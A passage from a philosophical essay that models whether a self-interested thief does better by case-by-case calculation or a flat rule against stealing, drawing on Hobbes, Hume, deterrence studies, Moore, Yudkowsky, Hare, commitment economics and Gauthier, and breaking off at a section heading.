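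Robson also suggests that if the first offence is painful enough, a rational person would never begin, even if later offences would be painless and profitable. That depends on how large the later profits are. If the first theft caused one-time guilt as bad as losing $1,000, only 13 safe thefts would make up for it.

### Hobbes, Kavka and Hume on unreliable judgement

Hobbes told the Foole that a lucky outcome does not make it reasonable to break an agreement, because nobody can "reckon on" luck beforehand. Darwall describes two readings of this argument in his lecture notes *Hobbes IV* (2008).

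On the simpler reading of Hobbes, people should do whatever has the best expected result given their evidence, and breaking an agreement never does. This makes Hobbes an opportunist who estimates the penalty to be very high. The obvious objection is that some breaches must be worth the risk if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain is large enough. Robson notes that Gregory Kavka himself put this objection clearly in 1983.

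Kavka himself reads Hobbes as recommending a rule. When the stakes are very high and the evidence is poor, it may be wiser not to trust one's judgement of individual cases, and to keep every agreement unless doing so threatens one's life. On this view, people cannot identify profitable breaches reliably enough, given what they stand to lose, even if such breaches exist.

When the stakes are high, a small error in judging the risk can turn a worthwhile theft into a bad one. If exclusion from all protection is as bad as losing $10 million, the break-even risk for a $100 theft is one in 100,000. A theft then gains $90 on average at a risk of one in a million, but loses $900 at a risk of one in 10,000. Nobody could tell these two risks apart by looking around a room. Darwall suggests a comparison with Russian roulette, played for prizes with a gun that has a great many chambers. If the player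 knows there are a million, the gamble is an ordinary one, similar to the risk people accept when they drive somewhere for fun. Refusing on principle looks much more sensible if the player can't tell whether there are a million chambers or a hundred.

Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, says that Kavka's Hobbes also has a radically risk-averse idea of rationality. That is a separate reason for the rule, because even someone who knew the risk exactly might refuse any chance of disaster. But an opportunist with the same attitude would also turn down the individual theft, so the case for a rule in particular has to come from unreliable estimates of the risk.

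An opportunist can count long-run effects too, so counting them does not make someone a rule-follower. As Worsnip explains, the rule-follower asks how well the rule serves them over many occasions, and keeps it even when breaking it would serve them better. Worsnip himself rejects this reading of Hobbes. On his account, people agree to set up a state out of self-interest, but the obligations this creates then bind them whether or not keeping them is in their interest, so the Foole would be wrong even if his estimates were perfect.

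Hume's warning to the knave is more about weakness than ignorance. He observed that knaves often intend to cheat secretly and in moderation, but then give in to an especially tempting chance and lose their reputation and everyone's future trust. Such a person may know the chance is risky and take it anyway.

To add this to the model, let t be the probability that a knave takes a chance they know to be risky. If they make no other mistakes, they average 40 − 200t when half the chances are safe, so they lose money if t is above 20%. When one chance in ten is safe, they average 8 − 360t and the limit is about 2.2%. But people who intend never to steal can also give in to temptation. If they take risky chances just as often, they average −200t when half the chances are safe, and the knave is still $40 ahead.

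Hume's remark therefore favours honesty only if planning to cheat a little makes people more likely to give in when they shouldn't. That likelihood would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points in the half-and-half world, or by a little over 2 points where safe chances are rare. The smaller increase is easy to believe of someone who habitually asks whether each theft is worth it. But Hume's only support is common observation, and nobody observes the knaves who never give in. Browne (2005), in *Morality and rationality*, concludes that neither Hume's appeal to prudence nor his appeal to guilt can support inflexible honesty.

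### How well offenders know the risk

People may estimate the risk correctly on average while those who break the law underestimate it. In *Crime, Punishment, and Expectations*, Hyman and Rahmati (2024) found that riders' average estimate of the chance of detection on Baltimore's light rail system was quite accurate, but people who wrongly believed it was lower were much more likely to break the law. The optimizer's curse would predict this. Breaking the law may also partly explain the low estimates, since people who get away with it have some reason to lower them.

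Several studies show that offenders learn in this way. In interviews with 1,046 convicted men in Nebraska, Horney and Marshall (*Risk Perceptions Among Serious Offenders*, 1992) found that the men based their estimates on how often their own offences had led to arrest. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found that high-risk young people in Denver updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, combining earlier beliefs with what they learned from their own crimes and arrests and from observation. Lochner (*Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, 2007) found that young men who committed crimes without getting arrested lowered their estimates. Estimates also tended to be higher where official arrest rates were higher, but they did not respond to information from random other people or to neighbourhood conditions.

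The most detailed evidence comes from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. They were 16 on average when they joined, and nearly all had committed serious crimes. Researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then once a year, and checked their answers against arrest records. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) uses these data to estimate that someone who committed one crime and was arrested for it rated the chance of getting caught 6.3% higher than if they had not been arrested. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), a later review of the Pathways findings, reports an average increase of about 5% after an arrest and a decrease after crimes that went undetected.

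More experienced offenders responded less to an arrest. That need not be a mistake, because someone with a long record already has a lot of information, so one more arrest should not change their estimate of the risk much. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating*, a 2026 analysis of the Pathways and Denver data, found that a recent arrest raised perceived risk considerably, but that the effect faded as people drifted back towards their earlier beliefs. This fading is harder to defend, because an old arrest is as informative as a new one unless policing has changed in the meantime.

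Even a thief who forgets nothing learns slowly when capture is rare. Suppose a clerk steals repeatedly from one till and thinks her risk of being caught each time is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. After twenty thefts without trouble, she may well feel safe, though she should be only about 73% sure that the risk is the lower one. Twenty thefts in a row will go unnoticed 96% of the time at the lower risk and 36% of the time at the higher one. She needs to be five-sixths sure, which would take 33 thefts without trouble. If the risk is actually 5%, she loses an average of $400 on each theft she commits to find out.

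Overestimating the risk of being caught does a would-be thief less harm than underestimating it, but the mistake lasts longer. Someone who wrongly thinks it is risky to steal from a till leaves it alone, and so never finds out that it was safe.

The Pathways offenders did not seem to make such fine distinctions. Loughran and colleagues report that people who saw a higher risk committed fewer crimes, but only when the perceived risk was above about 30%. The thief in the example has to distinguish 0.2% from 5%, both far below that level. Crime may have seemed worthwhile to these offenders at any risk under 30%, in which case ignoring small differences was no mistake. The figures also describe general beliefs about types of crime, and offenders may judge a particular shop or car more carefully.

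Penalties had surprisingly little effect, given that in the formula 100 − 10,000 × p, doubling the penalty matters as much as doubling the risk. When Pathways researchers compared similar offenders, those sent to institutions reoffended about as much as those on probation, and longer stays did not reduce reoffending. In Hyman and Rahmati's simulations, changing the fines people expected also had little effect, while raising the perceived chance of detection had an appreciable one. The Pathways result is only indirect evidence about how offenders calculate, because experiencing a punishment is different from weighing it in advance. Still, neither study suggests that people multiply risk by penalty the way the opportunist does.

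One finding suggests that some offenders allow for uncertainty in their estimates of the risk. For crimes that bring in money, the perceived risk of being caught deterred people more if they were unsure of their estimates, at least when those estimates were low. A thief who treats an uncertain risk as a larger one is roughly making the Bayesian correction.

The Nebraska and Pathways samples consist of people the courts had already dealt with, so all of this evidence leaves out thieves who have never been caught. Those thieves may be better judges of risk, or simply luckier.

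### Correcting the estimate or banning the act

A thief who knows about these errors does not have to choose between ignoring them and giving up theft. Take the harder world again, where one chance in ten is safe and the thief is right 90% of the time. Acting on every favourable impression loses $28.80 per chance, and never stealing yields 0. Suppose the thief takes a second, independent look at every chance that seems safe, and steals only if it still seems safe. Of a hundred chances, about nine now pass, and about eight of those really are safe. The average is

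0.1 × 0.81 × 80 − 0.9 × 0.01 × 400 = +$2.88 per chance

which beats the ban, though not by much. Only eighteen chances in a hundred call for a second look, so the plan pays as long as a second look costs less than $16, counting both the time and any suspicion it causes. It also requires the second look to be truly independent. If the thief missed a hidden camera the first time, looking again from the same spot may not help.

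If no second look is possible, a thief who corrects the estimated risk doesn't steal in this world and so ties with the honest person. The argument that an opportunist can copy any rule still applies, with the corrected estimate in place of the true risk. In this model, a ban on stealing can beat only a thief who doesn't correct the estimate or corrects it wrongly.

Many thieves would get the Bayesian remedy wrong. Ben-Haim objects to it by asking where the necessary probabilities would come from. A thief needs to know how common safe chances are and how often they misread them, while someone who never steals needs neither figure. As the clerk's case showed, experience provides this information slowly and through losses. In the half-and-half world, a thief who believes their error rate is 10% when it is really 20% will go on stealing and lose $8 per chance.

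But choosing the ban also means guessing one's error rate, and a person who adopts it when their real rate is 5% gives up $28 per chance. Only the expected error rate matters, because the opportunist's average, 40 − 240e, falls by the same amount with each extra point of error. Someone who thinks their rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25% should therefore use 15%, at which stealing still brings in $4 per chance, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to adopt the ban. The ban is better for people who have reason to expect a high error rate, or who know that they tend to overrate their own judgement.

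Someone who calculates the risk perfectly has no such reason. For that person, e is zero, so stealing again makes $40 per chance. Other thieves' mistakes about their own risks are no reason for that person to stop.

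## Flat bans, safety margins and exceptions

Besides taking a second look, people who know their judgement is unreliable can keep a *safety margin* by stealing only when the estimated risk is far below the break-even risk. They can also set a *cap*, such as never taking anything worth more than $20, and choose freely within it. The best policy depends mainly on the kind of mistakes a person makes.

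### How wide a margin should be

For the usual $100 theft, the break-even risk is 1%. Suppose the thief's estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. Whatever the estimate is, the true risk is equally likely to be a tenth of it, exactly the same, or ten times as high. The true risk then averages

(0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.7

times the estimate. The expected gain depends only on this average, so the thief should steal only when the estimate is below 1% / 3.7, or about 0.27%. An estimate of 0.5% looks comfortably safe, but a theft at that level loses $85 on average. The thief overestimates as often as he underestimates, but the underestimates cost more, because the true risk can lie much further above the estimate than below it.

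| Estimates can be wrong by a factor of | Average true risk, as a multiple of the estimate | Highest estimate worth acting on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never wrong) | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.86% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 33.7 | 0.03% |

A margin is a simple way to make the Bayesian correction, since the thief only has to work out the threshold once. It suits someone whose estimates are rough but honest, as long as enough chances to steal fall below the threshold. If almost none do, the margin amounts to a ban. This happens when losses are large, because the threshold is then lower than any risk a person could estimate by watching a shop.

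Testing whether a theft is safe also takes time. Suppose one opportunity in twenty passes the test, and those that pass are worth $60 on average. Testing then brings in an average of $3 per opportunity, which may be less than the time it takes to find the cameras is worth. If a theft brings in only $10, testing can't be worth more than 50 cents per opportunity, and almost anyone would do better with a ban, which requires no testing.

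To choose a margin, a thief also has to know whether their estimates are off by a factor of two or ten. Heidi Hurd, a philosopher of law, thinks people should learn this by making mistakes. In *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)* (2005), she wants her children to second-guess rules they suspect are wrong and to be penalised when they misjudge, because the penalty teaches them and others why the rule exists. That is good advice where mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly. But most risky thefts go unpunished, so a thief learns slowly and with great harm along the way. That favours a ban, or at least a much wider margin than seems necessary.

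A cap on the value of each theft reduces the harm from misjudging risk, though it doesn't make misjudgements less frequent. Suppose a shop gives a warning to anyone it catches with goods worth $20 or less and calls the police about anything larger, and the thief minds a warning as much as losing $200. A $20 theft with a 5% risk of being caught then gains the thief $10 on average, so mistaking that risk for 0.2% does the thief no harm. A thief who judges risk badly but can tell a small theft from a large one may therefore do better with a cap than with a safety margin.

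### When temptation affects the estimate

So far, the thief's errors have been equally likely to go either way. A *self-serving bias* tilts a person's judgement towards the conclusion that benefits them. In the chapter "Ethics in Relation to Conduct" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore thought this was nearly always a problem when people consider breaking a moral rule. He reasoned that they usually consider it because they strongly want something that breaking the rule would bring them.

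Averaging several independent estimates reduces random error, but not a bias that affects every estimate in the same way. The average of four estimates has half the typical random error of one. But if wanting the money makes every risk look a fifth as large as it is, the average of a hundred estimates will still be a fifth of the true risk, and the thief will only be more confident in it. A thief who knew about this bias could correct for it by lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.2%, if the bias were constant. But it probably grows with the prize, and someone who could accurately sense how strong it was each time would hardly be biased.

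Temptation can also affect when a person stops thinking. The careful thief of the previous section took a second look at every chance that seemed safe, and stole only if it still seemed safe. A tempted thief is more likely to steal as soon as a chance looks safe, and to look again only when it looks risky. Suppose half of all chances are safe and each independent look is right 90% of the time. These are the average results per chance, ignoring the effort of looking.

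| Number of looks allowed | Steals only if every look is favourable | Steals as soon as one look is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$16.00 | +$16.00 |
| 2 | +$30.40 | +$1.60 |
| 3 | +$28.96 | −$14.24 |
| 5 | +$23.62 | −$41.90 |

Both thieves see equally well, and they start from the same $16. Yet by the third look, the tempted thief would do better with a ban. He rarely misses a safe chance to steal, but he has a 27% chance of talking himself into a risky one, compared with 10% after a single look. The extra looks make him worse off because he uses them only to reverse decisions not to steal.

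He could decide in advance to require two favourable looks. That is a good rule if he keeps it, but he will have to apply it just after the second look has gone against him. A ban is easier to police, because people can tell whether they have stolen without estimating anything. A thief with a margin of 0.27% can exceed it without noticing, by estimating 0.2% where a disinterested person would estimate 2%.

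It is hard to say how strong this bias is in a typical thief. Wishful thinking would help explain why offenders tend to underestimate the risk, but so would the optimizer's curse or a run of luck.

Moore nevertheless concluded that people should never break a generally useful rule. He accepted that they sometimes should, but thought they can never know when. He compared the chance that the rule is right in a particular case with the chance that a person who sees an exception is correct. This comparison can favour the person. If the rule gives the right answer in 90% of cases, and wrongly following it is as bad as wrongly breaking it, someone who judges correctly 95% of the time should judge for themselves. Moore's "never" therefore depends on a low opinion of human judgement, which he supports with general remarks about ignorance and desire.

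He also limited his advice to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. Where some kind of theft is common, he thought it very doubtful that one person does any good by abstaining, even if everyone would be better off without it.

### Rules that bind against one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a more elaborate version of Moore's worry in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that people evolved to sincerely believe they are acting for their group's good while benefiting themselves. Someone who wants to seize power may honestly think the tribe would be better off with him in charge, because ancestors who thought the same left more descendants. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, someone's belief that the tribe would benefit from his taking power is only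 weak evidence that it would.

His remedy is a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when cheating really would benefit the tribe. He chose this odd wording because if the rule covered only cheating that *seems* beneficial, people would reply that theirs really is.

Yudkowsky still justifies the rule by its consequences, and he would not apply it to reasoners whose estimates are well calibrated. He says that creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated how much their own gains harmed others, would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. The case for a ban on stealing therefore depends on which way a person's judgement is biased, and someone who is already too timid needs encouragement to take good chances.

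In *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky defines an *ethical injunction* as a rule against doing something even after concluding that it is right. His example is an AI that shuts itself down whenever it decides it should deceive its programmers. A person applies a safety margin before reaching a verdict, but someone following an injunction takes a particular verdict as a sign that something has gone wrong.

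This reasoning can be sound. Suppose one proposed bank robbery in a thousand would do more good than harm, and people always recognise that one but wrongly approve 1% of the others. About ten of every eleven robberies they approve would then be mistakes, so refusing them all is the better choice, as it was for theft when chances to steal safely were rare.

Yudkowsky's second reason for injunctions is that some acts, which he calls "black swan bets", usually turn out well but occasionally go badly wrong for reasons the person never considered. If a safe theft, usually worth $80, also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unforeseen $100,000 loss, perhaps because a guard gets hurt, it loses $20 on average. A thief would be slow to learn this from experience, with a 37% chance of getting through a thousand thefts without such a loss.

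An opportunist can answer that a sensible person would include both dangers in the calculation and steal if the result were still positive. Yudkowsky replies that the same mind has to make the correction, and its reasoning about its own bias may be biased too. He adds that people should at least decide whether they have outgrown a rule before they are tempted to break it. He also notes that those who come to him after rethinking their ethics always want more leniency.

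If people made only random errors in correcting their rules, some would conclude that they had been too lax, so a shift in one direction does suggest bias. But people who have decided to be stricter don't need anyone's permission, and may be less likely to argue about it. The first reply is better, but it doesn't rule out every correction, because a person can choose a margin or a list of exceptions long before any particular temptation arises.

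Yudkowsky does not claim that injunctions should hold in every possible case. One of his examples is a rule against ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs sneaked onto a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme. The watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. They didn't warn him, because they decided it would endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to criticise the decision. The saboteurs had little to gain personally, which makes their case very different from that of someone who finds a noble reason to rob a bank.

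### The charge of rule worship

Even if people are right to distrust most apparent exceptions, they may sometimes know that breaking the rule is better. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart (1956) asked why anyone should keep the rule then. Utilitarians think that morality is about producing the best consequences for everyone. An *extreme* utilitarian, in Smart's terms, judges each act by its consequences, while a *restricted* utilitarian judges acts by rules and uses consequences only to choose the rules. Smart, an extreme utilitarian, thought it mere superstition, or "rule worship", to keep a rule after working out the consequences, fully trusting that the calculation is impartial, and knowing that breaking the rule would prevent some misery. In the later book *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he suspected the same of some deontologists, who think certain acts are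 wrong even when they would have the best results.

Smart's charge is compatible with Moore's and Yudkowsky's views, because he assumes knowledge that they think people rarely have. He also says, in a passage that Semantron (2020) reproduces, that extreme utilitarians have good reason to trust common-sense rules when their own interests are involved, because they are likely to miscalculate in their own favour. His example is an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. But he considers these rules only rules of thumb, which people need not follow when they really do know better.

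Hurd agrees with Smart about known exceptions. She lists many reasons to follow rules, such as the risk of making a mistake and the danger that less capable people will copy a justified breach. She thinks that a person should break the rule if doing so is still better after counting all of these reasons, and that the chance of misjudging some other case is irrelevant.

That chance is irrelevant only if today's breach leaves later behaviour unchanged. Moore thought a breach would change it, because people who have once approved of a generally wrong act become more likely to approve of it when circumstances don't justify it. If so, a safe theft can do more harm than good, just as Hume's knave can lose by planning to cheat a little. Hurd could accept this and count the effect among the harms of the first theft, as a well-informed opportunist would.

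R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, tried to keep both Smart's standard and Moore's firmness. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he described two levels of moral thought. At the *critical* level, people judge by consequences, with full attention to the facts. Hare imagined an "archangel" who could always think this way because it knew everything relevant, reasoned instantly and had no bias towards itself. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as not stealing, and feel guilty if they break them. Hare called someone who could think only at this level a "prole". He thought real people are a mixture of the two, and should rely on their principles in daily life and use critical thinking mostly to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them.

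On Hare's view, a person who keeps the rule against stealing is not worshipping it. They keep it because they expect to do better by the archangel's standard than if they tried to imitate the archangel in every shop. The archangel itself would need no such rule, and would take something whenever that was best for everyone. This is Smart's conclusion for someone who never miscalculates. (The archangel cares equally about everybody, so it would turn down many thefts that the selfish opportunist would commit.)

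It is hard to know when to set the rule aside. Hare thought philosophy could not settle this in general, because it depends on how far people trust their own thinking and character at the time. But self-serving bias affects exactly this kind of judgement. A thief who overrates an opportunity to steal may well overrate his ability to assess it too.

Some signals for reconsidering a rule are harder to abuse. One is a conflict between two principles. If a person can save a life only by stealing medicine, they can't follow both principles, so they have to think. A chance to steal $100 safely creates no such conflict. On Hare's scheme, a real emergency may therefore be a reason to reconsider whether to steal, but the apparent safety of a theft is not.

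A sceptic can also ask why people should trust their own judgment when choosing a rule if they can't trust it in each case. The usual answer is that people choose rules when they are calm, have less at stake and are considering many cases. Calm probably does help. *You Are Not As Ethical As You Think*, a popular summary of research on ethical behaviour, reports that mentally overloaded people are more likely to cheat on a task, because resisting takes effort. Considering many cases together also helps, because people are less biased towards taking $100 when they don't have a particular $100 in front of them.

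The claim about stakes is only half true. Someone who chooses a rule for the next hundred chances to steal has less to gain that evening, but their decision covers a hundred times as much money. Any mistake in the rule is also repeated in every case. People can choose rules selfishly too, for example by being strict about shoplifting, which doesn't tempt them, and relaxed about their taxes.

Calm people can misjudge their later selves too. John's *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence that people frequently choose commitment contracts that don't suit them, such as savings plans that penalize them for missing payments they then miss. The paper focuses on people's imperfect knowledge of their own time-inconsistent preferences. Overconfidence about future income or attention could have the same effect. A calm choice may therefore be less biased but still wrong, because the person making it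 knows less about the cases that will arise.

### Why the best limit is often a cap

Economists have modelled this trade-off directly. The agents in their models know something useful about the case at hand that nobody could have written into a rule beforehand, but temptation also makes them want more than they would have approved in advance. The discussion so far has assumed that temptation distorts what people believe, not what they want, but both distortions lead people to overstate the case for acting.

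Suppose a woman draws on her savings every month for house repairs. Before each month, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. When the month comes, she knows the right amount but is tempted to draw $30 more. Nobody else can check what she needs. Suppose also that the harm from drawing the wrong amount is the square of the error, so being $20 off is four times as bad as being $10 off.

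If she chooses freely, she always draws $30 more than she needs, and the harm is 900. If she always draws $50, she ignores what she knows about her needs, and the harm averages 833. A cap of $70 works much better, lowering the average to 540. She still overspends by $30 when she needs less than $40. When she needs more, she draws exactly $70, which is her average need in those months.

That match makes $70 the best cap. A cap of $80 would be too loose, because it would bind when she needed more than $50, and her needs in those months average only $75. A cap of $60 would be too tight, because it would bind when she needed more than $30, and her needs in those months average $65. A minimum withdrawal would not help, because temptation never makes her want too little.

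| Extra amount she wants | Best cap | Harm with free choice | Harm with the best cap | Harm if she always draws $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None needed | 0 | 0 | 833 |
| $10 | $90 | 100 | 87 | 833 |
| $30 | $70 | 900 | 540 | 833 |
| $50 | $50 | 2,500 | 833 | 833 |

In the last row she wants $50 even in a month when she needs nothing. Since $50 is also the best fixed amount, the cap binds every month and leaves her nothing to decide. If her temptation were any larger, she should still have no discretion, even though she knows exactly what she needs, because the temptation is too large compared with how much her needs vary from month to month. In the first row she has no temptation, so any limit could only make her worse off.

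Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found the same pattern for a central bank that knows more than the public about the economy but is tempted to create surprise inflation. Under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a cap on inflation, with free choice below it. The cap gets tighter as the temptation grows. In their main example, the best rule leaves the bank no discretion once it would choose inflation at or above the best fixed rate even when its private information gave it the strongest reason to keep inflation low.

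They also found that the best cap does not depend on the bank's past choices, so a run of high inflation neither tightens nor loosens it. This holds only under a condition on how the bank's private information is distributed, and they give examples in which the best rule does depend on the past. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2014), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a different model of the economy, in which the best rule does not remove discretion in the long run.

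In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who want to save but are tempted to spend. They proved that if there is an upper limit to how urgent a person's needs can be, the best commitment always includes a minimum level of saving, or equivalently a cap on spending. They explain that no real need could justify the largest demands, so a person's knowledge of their own needs is no reason to allow them. The best cap is lower still, because it is worth refusing a few real needs to stop many exaggerated ones.

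Theft is a yes-or-no choice, so the closest comparison is their simplest case, which has only two levels of need. Suppose money today is worth one and a half times as much in an emergency as in an ordinary month. If temptation is mild, people can allow themselves a small and a large withdrawal and will pick the right one each time. If it is stronger, they can still tell the two kinds of month apart, but only by allowing themselves to spend too much in an emergency. Once temptation alone makes money today seem worth one and a half times as much, an ordinary month feels like an emergency, and they do best to withdraw the same amount every time. By the same reasoning, if every chance to steal feels to someone like the rare good one, they should treat all chances alike. The average theft in the basic example loses money, so they should never steal.

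A simple cap isn't always the best rule. Amador and colleagues show that if moderately large needs are much rarer than slightly smaller ones, people can do better by also forbidding some amounts below the cap. People who would have drawn a forbidden amount must then take either more or less, and the rule helps if enough of them take less. In other cases, the best rule requires people who want to draw more to waste some money as proof that they need it. If there is no limit to how urgent needs can be, and extreme needs are common enough, it may be best to have no cap.

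### Enforcing limits and writing in exceptions

A limit works only if something makes the person keep to it later. In the savings model, people can lock part of their money in an account until the next period. It is less obvious what would hold back someone tempted to steal. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro suggested that people who accept an authority may come to repress their reasons for disobeying it, or feel too guilty to act on them, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Hurd replies that Ulysses needed real ropes because willpower was not enough. She recommends changing one's circumstances instead, and lets other people drive whenever she can so that she won't be tempted to second-guess red lights. A clerk who doesn't trust herself could likewise ask not to close the shop alone.

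Some exceptions require no discretion. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify a person's needs, a contract could specify the right spending for each need and there would be no trade-off. A rule against breaking into a neighbour's house can safely make an exception for when the house is on fire, because anyone can see a fire and wanting the neighbour's silver doesn't cause one. An exception for when nobody would ever find out is much worse, because only the person who wants the silver can check whether it applies.

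An exception can also change the cases that come up. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunctions*, a summary on the website where Yudkowsky's essays appeared, discusses a priest who learns in confession that someone is planning a murder, where breaking the seal of the confessional just this once would apparently do a great deal of good. The would-be murderer confesses only because he expects the priest to keep silent. If priests were known to make an exception for murder, people planning one would stop confessing it, and the priest would never get the chance to use the exception.

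## Being recognised as someone who would steal

An opportunist who calculates perfectly can take into account how others will react to each theft, but the economist David Friedman points to a loss that this calculation misses. He grants that if someone could steal with no possibility of being caught, doing so would be in that person's interest, in the long term as well as the short. But he argues that it is not in a person's interest to be someone who would steal in that situation, because other people may sense this from earlier behaviour without ever catching the person stealing.

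He suggests imagining that everyone's forehead shows whether they would steal if they had a good opportunity. Any employer could then turn away even an opportunist who never miscalculates, as the shopkeeper who hires only honest people tries to do.

Real foreheads show much less, so the strength of the argument depends on how well people can read each other.

### Gauthier's two kinds of people

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what brings the greatest gain, given what they expect others to do. A *constrained maximizer* keeps to mutually beneficial arrangements with people they expect to do the same, even when cheating would bring a greater gain. Towards everyone else, they act like a straightforward maximizer.

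Suppose two people meet in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3. If neither does, each gets 1/3. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0.

If dispositions were fully visible, nobody would cooperate with opportunists, so they would get 1/3 from every meeting. Constrained people would get 2/3 from each other and 1/3 from opportunists. In a population with equal numbers of both, constrained people would average 1/2.

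This advantage does not depend on reputation. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), Gauthier imagines that each person faces such a dilemma only once in her life, so she has no later dealings to protect. If she and her partner can recognise each other's dispositions, she still does better by choosing to be a conditional cooperator. Gauthier calls this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist". It benefits her because a partner who is a conditional cooperator will cooperate only with another.

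Real people are at best translucent. Let r be the share of the population that is constrained. Let p be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that an opportunist fools a constrained person and exploits them. In all other cases, neither cooperates and both get 1/3.

A constrained person gains an extra 1/3 by meeting and recognising another, and loses 1/3 by meeting an opportunist and being fooled. The expected payoff is

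1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

An opportunist gains an extra 2/3 by meeting a constrained person and fooling them, and so expects

1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger than the second when

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

Moving the terms in q to the right gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is constrained, the right side is 3, so to do better than opportunists, constrained people must recognise each other more than three times as often as opportunists fool them. Suppose opportunists fool them 20% of the time. If constrained people recognise each other 80% of the time, they average 0.433 and opportunists average 0.400. If they recognise each other only 60% of the time, both groups average 0.400.

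| Constrained share (r) | Ratio p/q must exceed | If p is 60%, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.01 | 29.9% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 28.4% |
| 50% | 3 | 20% |
| 20% | 6 | 10% |
| 10% | 11 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.6% |

Even when nearly everyone is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 2. If people judged character by tossing a coin, the ratio would be at most 1. When constrained people are rare, they need to be almost impossible to fool, because they meet so few partners who could make up for their losses.

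*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) includes accidents that this calculation leaves out, in which one constrained person trusts another who fails to return the trust. With these payoffs, the victim loses 1/3 and the accidental exploiter gains 2/3. The condition keeps the same form when these accidents are included, but p becomes the chance that one constrained person recognises another, whether or not the recognition is mutual. This makes p easier to compare with the results of experiments, which usually measure individual judgements.

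Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument treats r as fixed. That makes sense for one person joining a population that simply follows its rules, but if the others are choosing their dispositions too, r depends on what they all expect. With p/q at 4, for example, constrained people do better than opportunists only if more than a third of the population is constrained. If people expect fewer than that, they will choose opportunism, and their expectation will come true.

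It is also unclear what constrained people are supposed to recognise. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that if each of two people will cooperate only if the other will, both may wait and neither cooperate. Defining a constrained person as someone who cooperates with constrained people would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a trait that people can identify independently, such as being ready to return a favour. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) adds that people must know how good everyone else is at detection, as well as being good at it themselves.

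Gauthier's constrained maximizer will cheat a known cheat, so it does not follow a flat rule. In the example with rates of 80% and 20%, someone who cooperated with everyone would average only 0.267, less than either of the other types. But a person who never steals does not have to trust thieves. A shopkeeper who would never cheat anyone can still refuse credit to people who look dishonest. Where refusing to deal is enough protection, the argument supports never stealing while taking some care about whom to trust.

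### Emotions that are hard to fake

Robert Frank, an economist, argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that people's emotions reveal their dispositions. Someone who feels guilty at the thought of robbing a friend will pass up safe chances to do it, but the guilt also affects their face and voice in ways that are hard to fake, which helps honest people find each other. A purely calculating person doesn't feel this guilt and so lacks its natural signs.

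Frank also explained why dishonest people don't disappear. Checking a stranger's character takes effort, which is worthwhile only if there are enough cheats. Multiplying Gauthier's payoffs by $9 gives each person $6 for mutual cooperation and $3 for mutual cheating, while a successful cheat gets $9 and the victim gets nothing. If honest people can spend $1 on checking and be sure of finding an honest partner, they keep $5. If they trust the first stranger they meet, they get an average of $6 times the honest share of the population, which is more than $5 when that share is above five-sixths.

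When more than five-sixths of people are honest, nobody checks. Cheats earn $3 more than honest people from the same strangers, so cheating spreads. When fewer are honest, honest people check and earn $5 from each other, while cheats can deal only with each other and earn $3. Honesty then spreads until about five-sixths of people are honest again. If checking cost $3 or more, honest people would earn no more than cheats who deal with each other, and honesty would die out.

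When the mix of honest people and cheats is stable, neither type does better on average. Frank's model therefore explains how honesty can survive among self-interested people, but it doesn't show that an individual in such a population would gain by being honest. The remaining cheats also keep everyone else alert. *When is Trust Robust?* (2024) finds a similar benefit from cheats in a different model, in which some people always cheat and others cheat only if they lose little by it. When there are fewer habitual cheats, smaller disturbances are enough to destroy a high level of trust.

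The weak point in Frank's account is the claim that the signals are hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) note in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that evolution should favour any mutation that lets cheats give the signals as easily as honest people do. One possible result is an arms race between better fakers and more sceptical observers, in which cooperation is frequent and exploitation is rare. Experiments can test how well observers now detect cheats.

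### Can people spot a cheat?

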